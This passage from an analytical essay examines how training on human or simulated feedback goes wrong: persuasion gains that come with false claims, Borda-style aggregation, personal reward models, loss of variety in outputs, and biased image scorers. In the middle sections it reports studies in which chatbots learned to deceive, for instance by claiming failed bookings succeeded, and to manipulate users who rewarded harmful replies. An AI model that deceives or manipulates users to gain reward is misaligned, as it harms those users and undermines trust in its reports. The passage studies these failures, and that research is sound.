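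*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) set two versions of a message in competition for an audience of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o mini. The messages were sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. The researchers trained language models to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second training method, the models also learned to predict the audience's written reasons. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages for each task against the original product description, biography or article.

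The table gives results for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task and model | Win rate | Messages with false claims before | Messages with false claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
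| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. In one case, a post about a bombing reported 80 deaths instead of 78. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. The 14% increase in deception in Llama's sales pitches is much less impressive, because it amounts to only about three more pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in deception from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look more exact than it was.

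Deception can't explain much of the success in sales either. Llama's win rate rose by nearly 6 percentage points, but it would have risen by less than 0.2 points even if each additional misleading pitch had gone from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, with the false claims as a side effect.

### What a simulated audience can establish

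El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated figure. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carried over to real people, at least for this task and model, but it doesn't show how real buyers respond to deception. A buyer who receives a watch case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, and the training included neither response.

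The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the personas' biographies with demographic details, the models still won more often after training, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But the average increase in false election claims disappeared, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. If a different description of the same kind of audience can remove an effect, the original experiment is a poor guide to how large that effect would be among real people.

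Williams and colleagues make a narrower claim, which needs less realism. They accept that their simulated feedback is unrealistic for many users, and that the advice conversations are especially contrived. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users reward harmful behaviour, because a model can learn during training to identify those users. *Who's in Charge?* provides some independent evidence that real users do reward such behaviour. They gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs.

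The experiment used a real training method with simulated users. It shows that if some users reward harmful replies and reveal who they are, ordinary training can teach a chatbot to treat those users differently. It can't show how many such users there are, how clearly they reveal themselves, or how soon they would change their minds. Simulated users are especially unreliable on the last point because they tend to be too agreeable. Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users because it would have been costly and possibly unethical, so the best evidence may have to come from companies' records.

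### What the remedies can and cannot fix

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. At any KL distance, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, but the small reward model's score was higher with it. The penalty therefore made the results look better than they were. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. The penalty is also an average over all outputs. If training changes the replies to 2% of users by a KL divergence of 50 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is only 1. A penalty that allows useful changes for everyone could therefore also allow drastic changes for a few.

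Stopping early is simple and often works, as it did for DeepMind's music generator. The stopping point doesn't have to be exact, because quality changes slowly near its peak. In the best-of-n example above, any n from 17 to 2,800 keeps at least 90% of the largest possible gain. But the score used in training keeps rising, so it can't show when to stop, and in AlpacaFarm the single GPT-4 prompt didn't show the decline either. The developer needs people to judge the output at intervals. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that stopping early keeps a picture generator from collapsing but doesn't remove the cause. Stopping early also does little against manipulation that appears in the first few rounds.

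Using several reward models can reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes if their mistakes differ. Suppose each of three models overrates one bad tune in ten, and the generator's reward is the lowest of the three scores. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one bad tune in a thousand. If the models learned from the same raters, they may all overrate the same tunes, in which case the extra models add almost nothing. Combining rewards for different qualities helped DeepMind's music generator, but it didn't remove the need to stop training early.

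Williams and colleagues tried something similar, using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This tactic was subtler and earned almost the same reward. Adding ordinary safety training data improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data.

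Fresh human data attacks misprediction more directly. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model four times on the same comparisons, the gold score didn't improve, but four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

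k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The last term, b·d·log k, is the benefit. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, replacing the reward model once, halfway to the peak distance, would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. The formula also can't hold for very large k, because it would then give unlimited improvement from ever shorter stages.

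New verdicts won't correct errors that convince listeners if people judge under the same conditions as before. A hundred more teachers who hear twenty seconds of each tune will approve the same undanceable ones. Fewer judgements, each made after a dance, would be more useful. If the generator has been changing its users' tastes, the change will also look like an improvement in fresh data from those users. A developer could check for this by comparing the users' verdicts with those of a group who never use the generator. Music Lab's separate worlds similarly revealed the effect of download counts. If the groups were alike at the start, a difference between them would show that something had changed the users' judgement, but the developer would still have to find out whether the users welcomed the change.

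## Whose taste the system learns

Most reward models learn from many people at once but give each tune a single score. The score is a fair summary when those people agree, but when they disagree, fitting the model still turns their choices into one ranking, using a rule the developer may never have thought about.

### One score for listeners who disagree

Say 55% of listeners rank three tunes A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The developer repeatedly asks a randomly chosen listener to compare two randomly chosen tunes, then pools the results. The table shows how often the tune in each row wins.

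| Tune | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

B has the highest average, although most listeners prefer A to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks works in this way, by their chance of beating a random alternative. They count the work itself among the alternatives, which changes the numbers but not the order. This rule is called the Borda count, after a voting system in which a candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each work any score.

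The fitting produces this result because the loss is lowest when each tune's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Here, that gives scores of 0 for C, 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. These scores imply that A beats B 37% of the time and C 73% of the time. A really beats each of them 55% of the time, so the two errors cancel out in A's average.

If an app has to play everybody the same tune, B is a fair compromise, because every listener ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. But B wins only because C is in the comparison, and A would otherwise beat B by 55 to 45. During training the generator supplies the tunes being compared, so if it learned to write fewer tunes like C, new comparisons could start to favour A even if no listener's preferences had changed.

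A more serious fault is that comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The shorter answer wins most comparisons, even though it saves most users only a little reading and could leave a poorer student without the money for college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct, however, if people disagree in a similar way about every work. Ratings out of ten would record strength of feeling, but they would also give more weight to people who exaggerate.

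The Borda count can reward dishonesty too. If all of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would win. A would still win if only about two-thirds of them did this. Hired raters have little reason to try it, but fans of a particular style on a public voting site might.

### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of verdicts for each work. In one version, the model assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced values, then predicts a comparison by drawing a value for each work and comparing them. The model could give B a value of 3, C a value of 2, and A a 55% chance of 4 and a 45% chance of 1. This reproduces every win rate in the table, which single scores couldn't do, and shows that A is the divisive tune. B still has the higher average, 3 to 2.65, but a developer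 who wanted tunes that some people love could now choose A.

The researchers tested the method on chatbot replies that raters had compared for helpfulness in one half of the data and for harmlessness in the other. They didn't tell the model which half a comparison came from. In another version of the method, which gives each reply an average and a spread, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. The drop correctly indicated that the raters had applied different standards.

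The researchers then scored each reply by the low end of its distribution, so a reply that was likely to fail either standard scored badly. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of a set of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The version with evenly spaced values did so for 32% when it used average values and 13% when it used the low end. It was also two points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. Scoring by the low end makes sense for safety, but with music it would favour tunes that nobody hates, while scoring by the high end would favour tunes with a few devoted admirers. Neither method can match tunes to listeners, because the distribution doesn't identify the admirers.

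A developer who knows which community each judgement came from can learn a separate score for each community. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) took 1.37 million pairs of comments from 187 Reddit forums and put the forum's name in front of each question. A model can then learn that users of r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources, while users of r/History don't insist on them. If the two groups of listeners in the example used different forums, each group would get its own favourite tune.

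Adding the forum's name made little difference to how well a reward model predicted votes. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points for forums on gender and sexuality, 0.8 for politics and 0.1 for science. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the name was redundant where it didn't help, and a question may often reveal which forum it came from. Another possible explanation is that the forums mostly agree about what makes a good comment. The researchers report a clearer benefit in generated replies. Human judges preferred replies from models trained with the forum's name, and automatic measures also scored them higher. Giving the wrong name made the replies worse.

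When a system learns from groups, the developer also doesn't need a record of any individual's votes. But each forum's score still pools its members' votes, so a member whose taste differs from the forum's is no better off than with a score pooled across everyone. The faults of forum votes also carry over.

### A score for each person

A personal reward model often represents each user by a short list of numbers, called a user embedding, and each work by another list. If one listener has weights of 2 for steadiness and −1 for ornament, a tune with steadiness 3 and ornament 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 for her. For a listener with the opposite weights, it scores −5. Training finds both lists from people's choices, but the numbers seldom have such clear meanings. PRISM-X's personalised model learned numbers of this kind, but people rated it only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled model on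 a 100-point scale.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, have a language model describe the user in words instead. It reads some of the user's past choices and any wishes they have stated, then infers what they want in the present situation, since the same person may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. From this it writes weighted criteria and scores each reply. It repeats the process several times, because one guess from a few choices is unreliable, and also scores the reply as similar users would. The final score is

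average of the user's own scores + average of similar users' scores

If a listener's own criteria give a tune 8 and 6, and those of three similar listeners give it 3, 4 and 5, the total is the sum of the two averages, 7 + 4 = 11. The similar listeners together count as much as the listener herself. This is useful for someone who has just joined, but for a listener with unusual tastes it shifts the totals towards the group's preferences.

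P-GenRM improved on earlier personal reward models by 2.31% on average, and using the repeated scoring and similar users added about 3% more. These gains are in predicting recorded choices, and they don't show that anyone would prefer a generator trained on the scores.

Personal scores require personal histories, so they lose the privacy that community scores preserve. One advantage of a written description over a list of numbers is that the user can read and correct it, but anyone else who obtains it can read it too.

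They can also reinforce a person's existing taste. If a listener has chosen only reels, her history contains almost no evidence about whether she likes slow airs. The generator will write more reels, she will choose among them, and the new choices will seem to confirm that she prefers reels. With political questions, the same process could give her more of the opinions she already holds. A developer could use some outputs to try things outside her predicted taste, but she would then see more work that she dislikes.

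### Why outputs become alike

A generator can also lose variety because raters tend to favour the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They used a dataset in which raters had marked chatbot replies separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal marks for correctness. Two base models then measured how typical each reply was by the probability they gave its text. Replies with more probable text tended to get higher marks for helpfulness. The researchers model the reward as

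reward = true quality + α log π₀(y|x)

where π₀ is the generator before training on feedback, and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, give or take 0.07. Putting this reward into the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Raising probabilities to a power γ above 1 exaggerates the differences between them. If the original generator writes three equally good tunes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a γ of 2 changes those shares to 66%, 24% and 11%, and a γ of 5 changes them to 92%, 7% and 1%. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would also learn the raters' bias more accurately.

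The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The researchers estimated α from log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If the per-token figure is an average, then for a reply of 100 tokens an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Raters may also have preferred familiar wording because it was clearer, since equally correct replies can differ in quality.

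Variety can shrink without any such bias if a reward model gives different scores to works that people like equally. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.2 between two equally liked tunes makes the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before training. For *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 replies to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when the replies were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. Part of that drop would occur with any scorer, because replies of similar quality differ less in their average ratings.

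Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar the outputs of different language models are. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times and compared the meanings of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

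These figures need a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will share a subject and a form even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But nobody gave the same requests to people, whose answers might be repetitive too.

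Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with many rarer comparisons. They are right that the answers don't fall into two clusters, but there is still very little variety. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

It is unclear how much of this comes from human feedback, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models lose most variety while learning from demonstrations and others during direct preference optimisation, and some end up more varied than the data they should match. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training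 data. A model can pick up a cliché like this by imitation, even if no rater preferred it.

Some of the lost variety is easy to recover. When *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one, the diversity of their creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse. Either way, the models could still write less typical jokes and stories, but seldom did when asked for just one.

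### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

A scorer trained on popular taste may mark down an unusual picture for the traits the user asked for. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four traits that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or blur. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version. The researchers then gave each scorer the altered caption and checked whether it gave the better match a higher score.

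| Scorer | Trained on people's preferences | Chose the better match |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

The language model that altered the captions also decided which picture was the better match, and its decisions agreed closely with people's. BLIP and CLIP, which only measure how well a picture fits its description, did best, so the captions weren't too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than guessing. In a separate test, the researchers edited happy faces to look angry. When the caption specified anger, HPSv3 chose the angry face only 19% of the time, while BLIP chose it 96% of the time.

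HPSv3's data collection probably contributed. Almost 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40. They had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part, and HPSv3 was trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%. These rules make the data cleaner by removing the pictures that divide people, but those are the pictures that would show whether anybody likes unconventional work.

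Other audits have found more specific tastes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested scorers on 16,000 edited photographs of faces and concluded that training on human preferences biases the scorers towards attractive faces. Scorers trained without preference data can also be biased. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, argue that LAION's aesthetic scorer reproduces the male gaze of Western art history. LAION used that scorer to select the training pictures for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion.

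Guo and colleagues object to letting general appeal override an explicit request. They accept that the scorers were built to measure general appeal, and a developer could defend marking down ugly pictures on the grounds that most users want attractive ones. Google's Nano Banana produced both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well, so a generator doesn't have to give up one to be good at the other.

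### A painting that its own time disliked

HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically score 10 to 15. The low score may be partly because few paintings look like the pictures HPSv3 was trained on, since about 10,000 other paintings averaged only 5.86. But some of the first people to see *The Scream* disliked it too. Munch painted it in 1893, and when he showed it in Kristiania (now Oslo) in 1895, a medical student publicly questioned his sanity. The picture bears a pencilled remark that only a madman could have painted it, which the National Museum of Norway attributed to Munch himself in 2021. Guo and colleagues note that people rejected whole movements, including Expressionism and abstract art, before coming to admire them.

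A generator that first learned to imitate the paintings of the 1890s and then trained on the choices of that decade's exhibition visitors would have to produce something like *The Scream* before anyone could reward it. If the chance of that was one in a million, then with β at 1 the picture would have to score almost 14 points above ordinary ones to make up half of the generator's output after training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, visitors would have to prefer it to an ordinary picture by a million to one.

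The visitors would have had no such preference. If 10% liked the picture better than anything else and 90% put it last, it would have a Borda count of 0.10, and training would make it even rarer. Pooled feedback could have led to it only through a series of intermediate pictures, each of which visitors liked better than the one before.

Later admiration doesn't mean that the first viewers were wrong about what they liked. Taste changed, partly because people saw pictures like this one, so the preferences that would have rewarded it depended partly on somebody painting it first. Rewarding whatever the public dislikes wouldn't work either. If later generations admire one rejected picture in a thousand, a generator trained to be rejected would fail 999 times in every thousand.

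Critics might have supplied a better signal. In 1894 four writers published a book about Munch's work, and in 1895 the Paris magazine *La Revue blanche* printed a version of *The Scream*. But a developer would have had to choose the right critics in advance, when others were just as confident about painters who are now forgotten. Choosing them would require comparing each critic's early verdicts on many works with the works' reputations decades later. Even then, influential critics would look more perceptive than they were, because their praise helps to make a reputation. The verdicts would also be few, so a reward model would have to extend them to new pictures, and a system trained hard against that model would learn to produce pictures that it scores too highly.

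A minority of admirers is easier to learn from, because the developer doesn't have to predict whose taste others will come to share. If 10% of visitors love a picture, scoring their judgements separately would keep the generator making pictures like it, whatever everyone else thinks. The developer would need to record who made each judgement and collect enough judgements from a small group to tell a shared taste from chance. The generator would still have to produce the first such picture before any ratings could reward it. Many of these minorities would love work that nobody else ever came to like, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to please them.

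Simulating a future audience would require a model that can predict how taste will change. Today's language models can't be tested fairly on *The Scream*, because they have learned from more than a century of writing about it. A fair test would train a model only on text from before 1893, show it that year's new pictures, and check its predictions against their later reputations. Success would still be weak evidence that the model could predict the next change in taste, because history offers only a few large shifts to test against. If a generator then trained heavily on the predictions, it would exploit their errors, and the future audience that could identify those errors wouldn't exist yet.
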